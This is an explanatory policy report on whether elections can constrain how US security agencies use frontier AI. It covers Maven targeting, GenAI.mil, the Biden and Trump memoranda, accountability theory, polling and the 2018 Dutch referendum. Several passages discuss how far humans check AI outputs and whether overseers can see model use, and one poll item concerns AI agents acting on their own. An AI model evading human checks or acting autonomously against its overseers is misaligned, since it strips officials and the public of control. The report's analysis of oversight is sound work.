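# Can elections constrain how security agencies use frontier AI?

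## How security agencies use frontier AI and who sets the rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In 2026 these are the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which answer questions in plain language, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Security agencies (armed forces, intelligence services and domestic security police) buy these models from the same companies that sell them to everyone else, and run many of them on secret networks. Whether elections can constrain that use depends on whether agencies use the models differently after electoral turnover (the replacement of a president, government or legislative majority at the polls), and whether the vote caused the change. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States.

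In democratic theory, elections should be able to constrain how security agencies use frontier AI, because voters give officials their power and can take it back. President Trump restated this theory in June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his order on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. He wrote that public trust in the armed forces rests on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability, from our democratic process" down to the people who carry out the mission.

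Voters can reward or punish only what they can see, and they see less of secret agencies than of any other part of the state. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, made this point to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes AI mass surveillance. He argued that secrecy keeps both the public and lawmakers from learning when a model makes a mistake, and that a supplier's trade secrets add to the government's own secrecy. He and Trump could both be right, because orders may pass reliably down the chain of command even if nobody outside can tell whether anyone followed them.

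### What the agencies do with the models

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which is used for intelligence analysis and targeting. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations around the world, already use it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

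*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of how Maven works. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence onto one map. The Middle East command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

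This kind of computer vision is narrow, since developers train each model for a specific task. Frontier models came later, as a layer on top. Analysts use them to ask questions in plain language, generate possible courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book on Maven is a source for CSIS, that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to the tenfold gain from computer vision.

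According to CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as giving a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both figures are for Maven as a whole. Neither Stanley nor CSIS gives a number for the language models' share, how many people checked each target, or how often a check changed the outcome.

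The Pentagon reportedly also uses AI to assess whether a strike would be legal, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. This use arguably deserves more attention than the speed, because legal review is one of the few points where rules made by elected officials are applied to an individual strike. More automation may follow. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* quotes Frank Whitworth, a former head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery, as promising commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence from Maven by June 2026. Whitworth was announcing a plan, which doesn't show how far the agencies have got.

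The public evidence on surveillance inside the United States is more about what AI models could do than what agencies have done with them. Guariglia shows that a language model could infer a person's tie to a mosque from website visits, social media activity and the location of their phone during services. Agencies can already buy much of this data from brokers, but his example does not show that any agency has made such an inference.

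Even less is known about cyber operations. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help cyber defenders. Offensive operations are almost entirely secret, but outsiders do know that an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software must choose between telling the maker and keeping the flaw for espionage. The National Security Agency once kept one that became known as EternalBlue, and hostile actors later found and used it. Guariglia expects such rediscovery to become more common because AI makes flaws easier for everyone to find.

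Of the agencies' uses of AI, office work has the most users but gets the least attention. Staff use the Pentagon's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, for tasks that range from writing job descriptions to preparing congressional reports, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a trial of AI for managing classification, the process that decides which information stays secret, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Outsiders depend on congressional reports and classification decisions for much of what they know about the agencies.

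### How large the use has become

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract allowed the government to spend up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025), though actual spending could be far lower. GenAI.mil opened that December to service members, civilian staff and contractors.

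Officials have since given conflicting figures for its use. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 2026, said 1.3 million people had ever used the platform. The Next Web then reported 1.5 million *daily* users, citing the department's chief technology officer. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. The officials may have counted different groups of people, but outsiders cannot determine the number of users even for this unclassified platform.

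The number of users is also a poor measure of how extensively they use AI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described an order for staff to run every product through AI before bringing it in. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed separate agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's label for systems holding information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted at the time that it was not clear how the Pentagon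 would use the tools there. Mazol has since said that frontier models will also go into special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with top secret clearance. He gave no user numbers for any of these networks.

### Who can change the rules

Five layers of rules govern all this in the United States. The table runs from the hardest to change to the easiest.

| Layer | Who can alter it | Example |
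|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose, three-quarters of the states to ratify | The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy law |
| Presidential memorandum | The sitting president alone | NSPM-11 |
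| Department directive | The head of the department | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems |
| Contract | The agency and the company together; the agency can also end it alone | The May 2026 agreements |

An episode from autumn 2026 shows the boundary between what a president can change by order and what requires legislation. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that existing AI regulations did not change, because changing them takes legislation. The Department of War likewise remains the Department of Defense in law until Congress acts.

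Statutes are hard to pass as well as hard to repeal. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data on Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and two years later Guariglia was still asking Congress to enact the bill. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a newer proposal that would require large AI contractors to report national security incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. Even if the proposal passes, those reports would not go to the public.

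A president can issue a memorandum alone. Trump ended NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, with one sentence in his own memorandum, NSPM-11. He also stated that NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and he ordered a classified annex, so some of the president's rules are secret.

Changes in presidential policy reach agencies and contractors quickly. Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and told agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, a firm that advises contractors, expect the memorandum's principles to appear as contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Contracts can also change quickly. After Anthropic insisted on terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons,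 the Pentagon shifted about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September 2026. The Pentagon wanted a lawful-use clause, which lets an agency use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's own policy. Such a clause adds no limits of its own, so any limits have to come from the layers of rules above the contract.

Some changes require no new rule. A testing requirement can remain in place while the people who would carry it out leave. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that tests new weapons, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*.

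### The chain from voter to model

Economists and political scientists would call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who then knows more about the work than the principal does. This gap does little harm when both want the same thing, but when their aims differ, the agent can depart from the instructions without the principal finding out until late, if ever. To limit this, the principal can choose the agent carefully, write rules in advance, inspect the work, and reward or dismiss the agent.

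With frontier AI in a security agency, the delegation runs through several hands:

voters → elected officials → appointees → career staff → AI system

Choosing a president gives voters only crude control over how security agencies use AI, because a single vote covers issues as different as taxes, health care and war. A voter can't use it to keep the president but reject the targeting software.

Maven shows how the rest of the chain works. Voters elected Trump in 2024. In March 2026 his deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme and move to the Pentagon's AI office. A serving officer directed it there, and more than 100,000 people now use it. In November 2026 Vincent asked the Pentagon who the director was, but spokespersons would not confirm a name. An anonymous source said that the colonel whose appointment had become public in August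 no longer held the post, and the office's website listed only its top two officials. A member of Congress using public sources that week could have traced responsibility for Maven to the appointees, but not to the director below them.

The link between staff and the AI system is different because problems can arise even if the model has no goals of its own, simply because staff cannot see how it reached its output. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls an opaque AI system inside a secret programme a "double black box". In NSPM-11, Trump defined the chain of command as a succession of *individuals*, which excludes the model, and made commanders and agency heads answerable for how their people use AI. That works only if people check what the model produces. Guariglia fears that they will approve its output without proper checks because they lack time or interest. That worry is reasonable at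 340 targets a day, but outsiders cannot assess it further without staffing figures.

AI companies know the models best, but they are outside the chain of authority that runs from voters to the security agencies. Trump told the agencies to make sure that no company can disable a model the agencies depend on, or materially alter it without the government's approval.

### Four tests of a constraint

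An election meaningfully constrains an agency if the result passes four tests: the agency's practice differs from what it would otherwise have been (effect), the vote caused the difference (cause), outsiders can check it (verification), and nobody can easily undo it (durability).

Mazol reports that the number of Pentagon users of generative AI rose from about 80,000 at the start of Trump's second term to 1.7 million in September 2026. The new government pushed adoption hard and probably sped it up, but these figures cannot show how much of the growth it caused, because other things changed too. In November 2024, while Biden was still president, Palantir and Anthropic announced their plan to bring Claude onto classified networks. The models have improved enormously since then, and Mazol himself links the doubling of Maven's users during 2026 to the war with Iran.

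Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to build profiles of citizens from location data that it buys. A candidate promises to stop this, defeats a president who had pledged to continue it, and signs a secret memorandum ending it on the first day in office. The agency switches the tool off. This case passes the tests of effect and cause, because the agency's practice changed and the election caused the change. It fails the test of verification, because both the order and the agency's compliance are classified, and the test of durability, because the next president can revoke the memorandum. Real voters would have only the president's word that the tool was switched off, so when verification fails, they cannot be sure of effect or cause either.

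## What voters can see and vote on

Voters can punish officials by removing incumbents who governed badly, and fear of removal makes other officials more careful. Voters can also select candidates whose aims and abilities they trust, and rely on them to behave well without being watched. Punishment and selection require voters to know different things.

### Punishing officials and choosing them

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) sets out the classic model of punishment. All politicians in the model are alike and pursue their own interests once elected, so voters ignore campaign promises and judge the incumbent only by how well they themselves have fared. The official first learns how favourable conditions are (θ) and then chooses how much effort to make (a). Voters see only the product, aθ, and re-elect the official if it reaches a bar, K. The official makes just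 enough effort to reach the bar, K/θ, if re-election is worth that effort, and otherwise makes none.

In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on Ferejohn's original article, Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a mistake in the article's solution. They showed that voters do better with a standard that drops over time than with a fixed one. This correction changes how strict voters should be but gives them no more information, and Ferejohn's point was that officials can take more for themselves as their information advantage grows.

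Voters can punish an official without knowing what the official did, as long as they feel the results. People notice a recession in their own lives, but someone whom an agency has profiled with a language model may never notice. Ferejohn also showed that voters have less control over an incumbent when they differ. If each group votes only on its own treatment, the incumbent can play the groups off against one another, so voters need to agree on a common measure, such as the state of the whole economy. Surveillance of a religious minority is a hard case for this theory because it leaves most voters no worse off.

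The theory of selection assumes that politicians differ. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012, first printed in 1999) treats voters as principals and politicians as their agents. Fearon argues that voters who believe some candidates are better than others will use their votes mainly to pick the better ones, even when this weakens the threat of punishment. These voters need to know what a candidate is like, and for secret programmes that includes what the candidate would do when nobody outside could find out.

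US governors provide decent evidence for both mechanisms. Other things equal, economic growth is higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs are lower, under governors who can run again than under those in their last permitted term. The same is true of re-elected governors compared with first-term ones, which suggests that voters also keep the more competent governors. But growth and taxes are among the most visible results of government, so this evidence may not extend to decisions that voters can't easily see.

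Punishment can also make selection harder. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) gives the example of a politician who has to monitor a bureaucracy. Suppose that a politician on good terms with the staff gets 8 points of compliance out of 10 with hardly any monitoring, while one on bad terms gets 4. With intense monitoring, the first gets 9 and the second gets 8. If fear of losing office makes both politicians monitor intensely, the bureaucracy behaves better, but the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 1, so voters have more trouble telling which one to keep. Whether voters benefit overall depends on how much damage the wrong politician does later.

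### A small model of deterrence

A simple inequality captures the threat of punishment. An official who is tempted by a forbidden use of AI, such as profiling citizens without legal authority, will refrain only if

p × d × V > g

where p is the chance that the use becomes public before the next vote, d is the fall in the official's chance of re-election if it does, V is the value of holding office, and g is what the official gains from the forbidden use. Set V at 100 and g at 2. The other numbers below are invented too, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

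| Programme | p | d | p × d × V | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, and voters care | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | Yes |
| Secret, and voters care | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | No |
| Open, and few voters care | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.8 | No |
| Secret, and few voters care | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | No |

Secrecy reduces p, and low voter interest reduces d. Because p and d are multiplied, the expected penalty falls from 8 to 0.05, a factor of 160. The threat of exposure would deter misuse of the secret programme only if exposure lowered the official's chance of re-election by more than 40 percentage points, which few scandals do.

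A cover-up might anger voters more than the conduct itself, which would raise d. In this example, though, concealment would have to more than quadruple the political damage to make up for the secrecy. Officials also act on their own estimate of p, which may be too high. After a big leak, they may behave for some years as though another were coming soon.

The timing of exposure also matters. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013, seven months after voters re-elected President Obama, who could not run for a third term.

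V has a weakness, too. In the model that Ashworth and colleagues use, politicians in their last period make the least effort they can because they don't face another election. The US Constitution bars President Trump from winning a third term, so elections constrain him only to the extent that he cares about his party and his successor. Ferejohn avoids the problem by suggesting that readers treat the competitors as parties, which last indefinitely and can discipline their officeholders. Career staff don't face voters, so V is zero for them unless an elected superior passes the pressure down.

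AI probably changes g. Guariglia told Congress that many protections once depended on surveillance being expensive, because following one person took a lot of work and nobody could reconstruct past movements. If a model can do the analysis cheaply, a forbidden use that once wasn't worth the trouble may become tempting, even though the law, the voters and the official haven't changed.

Secrecy also makes it harder for voters to select trustworthy politicians. To use the same numbers, suppose that half of all politicians would order the forbidden use and half never would, and that voters can't tell them apart. An incumbent finishes a term without a scandal. If misuse comes to light 80% of the time, the clean record raises the chance that the incumbent is trustworthy from 50% to 83%. If the programme is secret and misuse comes to light only 5% of the time, the chance rises to just 51%, so voters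 learn almost nothing from the clean record.

### What agencies have to publish

Civilian agencies in the United States must publish inventories of their AI uses that list what each system does and which office runs it. Congress wrote this requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Anyone can look up how the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI, but no such inventory covers the agencies that do most of the secret work.

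Patel (2023) describes the act's exemptions in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators on behalf of the Brennan Center. The act exempts the intelligence agencies from all its requirements and excuses the Defense Department from keeping an inventory. Other agencies must publish theirs, but only "to the extent practicable" and consistent with rules that protect law enforcement and national security information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI kept these exclusions and added one for "national security systems", a legal category that covers all intelligence activities and classified systems. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the act's exemptions do not depend on it.

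Patel also objected to draft guidance from the White House budget office that would let agencies leave out even programmes that officials had already described in testimony to Congress. The draft would also let an agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum safeguards for some sensitive systems without having to report the waiver publicly. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

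An inventory is only as complete and accurate as the agency's records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that the FBI did not track which outside facial recognition systems its employees were using. The FBI could not have produced a full public list that year even if the law had required one.

The public learns about agency AI mostly from speeches, press releases, budget documents, court cases and leaks. Sometimes this information comes out before an election. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2020 that the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security had compiled reports on journalists who published leaked documents. Patel describes how the same office, also in 2020, assembled dossiers on racial justice protesters and used Tangles, a tool marketed as AI, to map the online presence of protesters and their friends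 and family. Tangles is much narrower than a frontier model. Three months after the *Post*'s report, voters replaced the president, but the pandemic and recession that year would make it hard to detect any effect of the episode on the result. In 2022, under the new administration, the department's inspector general found that the office still lacked comprehensive policies for collecting such material and protecting privacy.

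### What Americans think about agency AI

Americans are worried about AI in general. The polling centre AP-NORC reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) that 64% of adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% think it is developing too slowly. About eight in ten say keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

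The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. On a question closer to the behaviour of agencies, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The pollsters didn't specify which people, so respondents may have pictured criminals or foreign governments rather than the National Security Agency.

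Few polls directly cover military or surveillance uses. One exception is an earlier poll from March, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 51% of adults opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Adults were almost evenly split on military surveillance "for security purposes," with 45% in support and 44% opposed. The youngest adults opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while the oldest supported it by 47% to 32%.

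Elected officials cannot draw a clear instruction from these answers. A narrow majority opposed AI target selection, but they may object to the yellow boxes that Maven draws around possible targets, to a plan suggested by a language model, or only to a machine that fires by itself. The surveillance question did not mention surveillance of Americans, and support might well have been lower if it had.

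A voter with a firm view also would not have known which party to choose. According to Labow, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, a gap within the poll's margin of error. The largest group, 39%, said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

### When concern becomes a vote

In *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection*, Aldrich and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and concluded that voters hold fairly sensible opinions on foreign affairs, that those opinions influence how they vote, and that politicians take notice. Political scientists had once assumed that foreign policy hardly affected elections because voters knew too little about it. For a foreign policy issue to affect votes, voters must have an opinion on it, that opinion must come to mind when they choose, and the candidates must visibly differ on the issue.

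War casualties can meet these conditions. Karol and Miguel (2007), in *The Electoral Cost of War*, compared US states and estimated that President Bush would have won nearly two percentage points more of the national vote in 2004 without the casualties in Iraq. Newspapers printed the names and home towns of the dead. There is no such public record of how language models are used in choosing targets, and the people hit by American strikes don't vote in American elections.

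For security agencies' use of AI, only the first condition seems to be met. Most respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll gave an opinion about AI targeting when asked by phone. But they may not think about the issue when they vote, and the parties had done little to offer them a choice on it.

The November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won control of Congress, are the best test so far of whether AI as an issue can sway votes at all. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office and state governor in which campaigns ran paid messages about holding technology companies to account. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two ads mentioning Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to conclude that its issue wins elections, but a count of ads is easier to trust than a claim about their effect. The themes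 it highlights include data centres, the cost of living, political favours for billionaires, the protection of children and the use of AI to deny health coverage, but not military or intelligence uses of AI.

Opposition to data centres also helped shape key races, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) lost. But Republicans were losing that night anyway, as the president's party usually does at midterms. To show that AI lost them votes, someone would have to compare these candidates with similar Republicans without that backing.

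In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues. Some of those who chose democracy may have had surveillance in mind, but their answers don't show whether they did.

Data centres fit Ferejohn's theory well, because people can see the building and the electricity bill. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of such opponents gave electricity costs as one reason. The chips in a data centre may also run an intelligence agency's models, but voters can't tell that from their bills. The 2026 results make it plausible that AI as an issue can decide a close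 race, but they give no evidence that security agencies' use of AI changed any votes.

### Mark Udall's defeat

Mark Udall, a Democratic senator from Colorado, had made secret surveillance one of his causes. As a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he knew about the phone records programme before the public did, but secrecy rules stopped him from describing it. In 2011 he could say only that Americans would be alarmed if they knew how the government was carrying out the Patriot Act. Snowden's disclosures proved him right 17 months before he stood for re-election in November 2014, when he lost by about two percentage points.

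Udall's defeat in 2014 is too little evidence to conclude that voters don't reward politicians who resist surveillance. Republicans gained nine Senate seats that year, in a midterm under an unpopular Democratic president, so he might have lost whatever he had said about phone records. His own campaign concentrated on abortion and contraception. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had issued the same warnings from the same committee, won re-election two years later by more than 20 points. His win is also too little evidence that resisting surveillance wins votes, because he ran in a safer state and a different kind of year.

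A useful study would need many races in which the candidates disagreed about surveillance but were otherwise well matched. Such races are rare, partly because the members of Congress who know most about secret programmes are the most restricted in discussing them during a campaign.

Whatever caused Udall's defeat, it still removed a critic from the committee. In December 2014, with weeks left in office and no election ahead of him, he gave a Senate floor speech describing findings from a classified internal CIA review of the agency's interrogation programme. The hope of re-election is supposed to keep officials honest, but it may also discourage some of them from speaking out.

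### The Dutch referendum of March 2018

A referendum lets voters judge surveillance separately from other issues. Dutch voters once had the chance to vote directly on the powers of their intelligence services. The United States has no national referendum, although some Americans voted on AI ballot questions in November 2026 (Gardner 2026, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*).

The Dutch parliament passed a new Intelligence and Security Services Act in 2017. The old law had allowed bulk interception of wireless signals only. The new one let the civilian service (AIVD) and the military service (MIVD) tap internet cables in bulk as well, keep the data for up to three years, and share unexamined data with foreign services. It also created a board to check the minister's permission before the services could use the most intrusive powers. Opponents called it the *sleepwet*, or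 "dragnet law". The act predates today's language models, but it governs the collection of data that such models can analyse and has rules on automated data analysis.

Under a law in force since 2015, citizens could demand an advisory referendum on most new acts by collecting 300,000 signatures. Five students in Amsterdam started a petition for one. It gained wide support after the satirist Arjen Lubach promoted it on his television programme, and it comfortably passed the threshold. The vote took place on 21 March 2018, the same day as municipal elections, which helped turnout reach 51.5%, far above the required 30%. 49.4% voted against the act and 46.5% in favour, with about 4% of ballots blank. The plurality against was enough to count as a rejection, which required the government to reconsider the act but not to withdraw it.

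On 6 April the cabinet announced that the act would take effect on 1 May, with changes. The services would have to use their powers in as targeted a way as possible, first under a policy rule and later under an amendment to the act. They would need permission each year to go on storing data from bulk interception, instead of keeping it for three years automatically. The cabinet also brought forward the deadline for assessing whether each foreign partner service was fit to receive data, and promised more protection for journalists.

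The cabinet let the services keep the power to tap cables in bulk, which had given the act its nickname. The services could still store the results for up to three years if they renewed the permission, and pass unexamined data abroad.

The Dutch government also abolished the law that allowed such referendums. The coalition parties had agreed to do this in October 2017, after voters rejected an EU agreement with Ukraine in a 2016 referendum. The lower house approved the repeal by 76 votes to 69 in February 2018, a month before the vote on the intelligence act, and the upper house followed in July. The government wrote the repeal so that citizens could not demand a referendum on it.

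On the four tests, the referendum scores as follows.

The vote had a partial effect. The rules on targeting and storage became stricter, but it is harder to judge how far practice changed. Bulk cable interception started slowly after 2018, partly because of technical problems and the new approval board, which parliament had created before the vote.

The case mostly passes the test of whether the vote caused the changes. The cabinet presented them as its answer to the vote, and it had been ready to bring in the act without them. But the vote didn't cause everything the cabinet listed. In October 2017, the coalition had already promised one of the items, an early independent evaluation of the act.

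**The Dutch case passes on verification, with limits.** The act, the amendments and the cabinet's letter are all public, so anyone can compare the promises with the law. To learn how the services behave, the public relies on the CTIVD, a watchdog that can inspect their secret files. In December 2018 it reported that the services had not yet built several of the new safeguards into their work, and that this created a high risk of unlawful conduct. Dutch voters therefore learned within nine months that compliance was falling short, which is much more than anyone could learn about the NSA from the American inventories.

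**Durability is weak.** The targeting rule went into the statute, so a minister cannot cancel it alone. But in 2024 a temporary act loosened some of the controls for investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands. The referendum law had been repealed six years earlier, so Dutch citizens who objected could not force a vote.

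## What a new president changed in the rules for military and intelligence AI

The 2024 US presidential election is the closest thing to a direct test of electoral turnover. Joe Biden signed the government's first comprehensive rules for AI in security agencies on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the vote. Donald Trump won, and in June 2026 he replaced those rules with his own. Most of the text of both sets of rules is public, so anyone can trace the changes, but it is much harder to find out whether the agencies then behaved differently.

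### What Biden ordered

Biden wanted the agencies to adopt AI faster as well as more carefully. In NSM-25, he warned that the country could lose ground to its rivals unless the government moved with "responsible speed". He told agencies to approve AI for secret systems faster, hire more technical staff and make it easier for companies new to government work to win contracts. The full text is in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI rules, under the title *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the memorandum, which is nearly 40 pages long, as by far the most comprehensive statement of US policy on AI and national security until then.

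The White House set the detailed limits in a companion framework issued the same day, which AGORA also holds. The framework banned nine uses of AI. Three of the bans mostly repeated existing law: agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to unlawfully suppress speech or discriminate.

The other six went further. Agencies could not infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, such as a face or a voice, or read people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. AI could not make the final decision on an asylum claim. Analysts had to warn readers when they circulated intelligence based solely on AI. AI estimates of how many civilians a strike would kill required rigorously tested systems and oversight by trained staff. A human had to stay "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop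 using nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans were narrower than they sound. The web visits, social media activity and phone location in Guariglia's mosque example are not biometric data, so the ban on biometric inference would not have applied. The ban on tracking people might have applied, but only if religion was the sole reason for the tracking, and an analyst can usually give another reason.

A larger group of uses counted as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. One example was labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions, train the operators and make someone accountable for the decisions. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully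 outweigh the remaining risks.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the safeguards for a year at a time, for instance if a safeguard unacceptably impeded critical operations. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing, and departments had to publish the total number every year. That would have given the public a limited measure of how often the agencies set the safeguards aside.

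### How long the rules lasted

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs a general executive order on AI and asks for a national security memorandum |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden issues NSM-25 and the framework |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes the 2023 order |
| 22 April 2025 | Deadline for agencies to start applying the framework's safeguards |
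| 9 January 2026 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signs a new AI strategy |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11 and revokes NSM-25 "and associated guidance" |
| 3 September 2026 | Deadline for the new governance policy, the classified annex and the update of Directive 3000.09 |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the "super intelligence" order |

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump eliminated Biden AI policies it considered harmful "immediately upon returning to office". That is accurate for the 2023 order, which he revoked on his first day. But NSM-25 formally stayed in force for another 501 days, compared with 88 days under Biden.

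Biden's framework gave agencies 180 days to start applying its core requirements, the safeguards for high-impact AI. That deadline fell three months into Trump's term, so enforcing them became the job of Trump's appointees.

Agencies had little reason to comply with the framework. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed another order, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, telling his advisers to review everything the government had done under Biden's 2023 order and to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The review covered NSM-25, because Biden had written it to fulfil one section of the 2023 order. An agency head who expected the framework to disappear was unlikely to prioritise cataloguing high-impact systems. Some agencies may have complied anyway, out of caution or because their staff had already done the work. Outsiders can't tell, because the inventories went to the president's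 national security adviser and not to the public.

### The two sets of rules compared

NSPM-11 is much shorter than the documents it replaced. Trump gave it four headings (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) and left most of the detail for officials to write later. The table compares its text, as published by the White House, with Biden's memorandum and framework.

| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 | Change |
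|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine specific bans | No use of AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance | List revoked; broad bans added |
| High-impact uses | A definition, examples and minimum safeguards | No such category; officials must write a new governance policy | Revoked; may return in the new policy |
| Inventories | A yearly list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | None | Revoked; may return |
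| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use, checks for bias, independent evaluation where practicable | "Rigorous" tests of all AI for security and function; common test methods within 120 days | Reworded: wider reach, less detail |
| Human control | Human accountability for high-impact decisions; specific rules for nuclear weapons and casualty estimates | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable; AI must be "steerable, and controllable" | Reworded; specific rules revoked |
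| Surveillance of Americans | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | Reworded |
| Reporting | Yearly reports to the president; public totals of waivers; oversight reports, public where possible | The new policy must include reporting requirements | Revoked; may return |
| Responsible officials | Chief AI officers, governance boards, privacy and civil liberties officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads | Reworded; specialist posts dropped |
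| Classified annex | Yes, partly on hostile uses of AI | Yes, within 90 days | Replaced; contents secret |

Civil liberties groups read this as deregulation. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Washington privacy organisation EPIC, argues that Trump paid lip service to constitutional rights. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), from the military affairs publication Small Wars Journal, describes the change more neutrally, as a move from putting governance first to prioritising speed.

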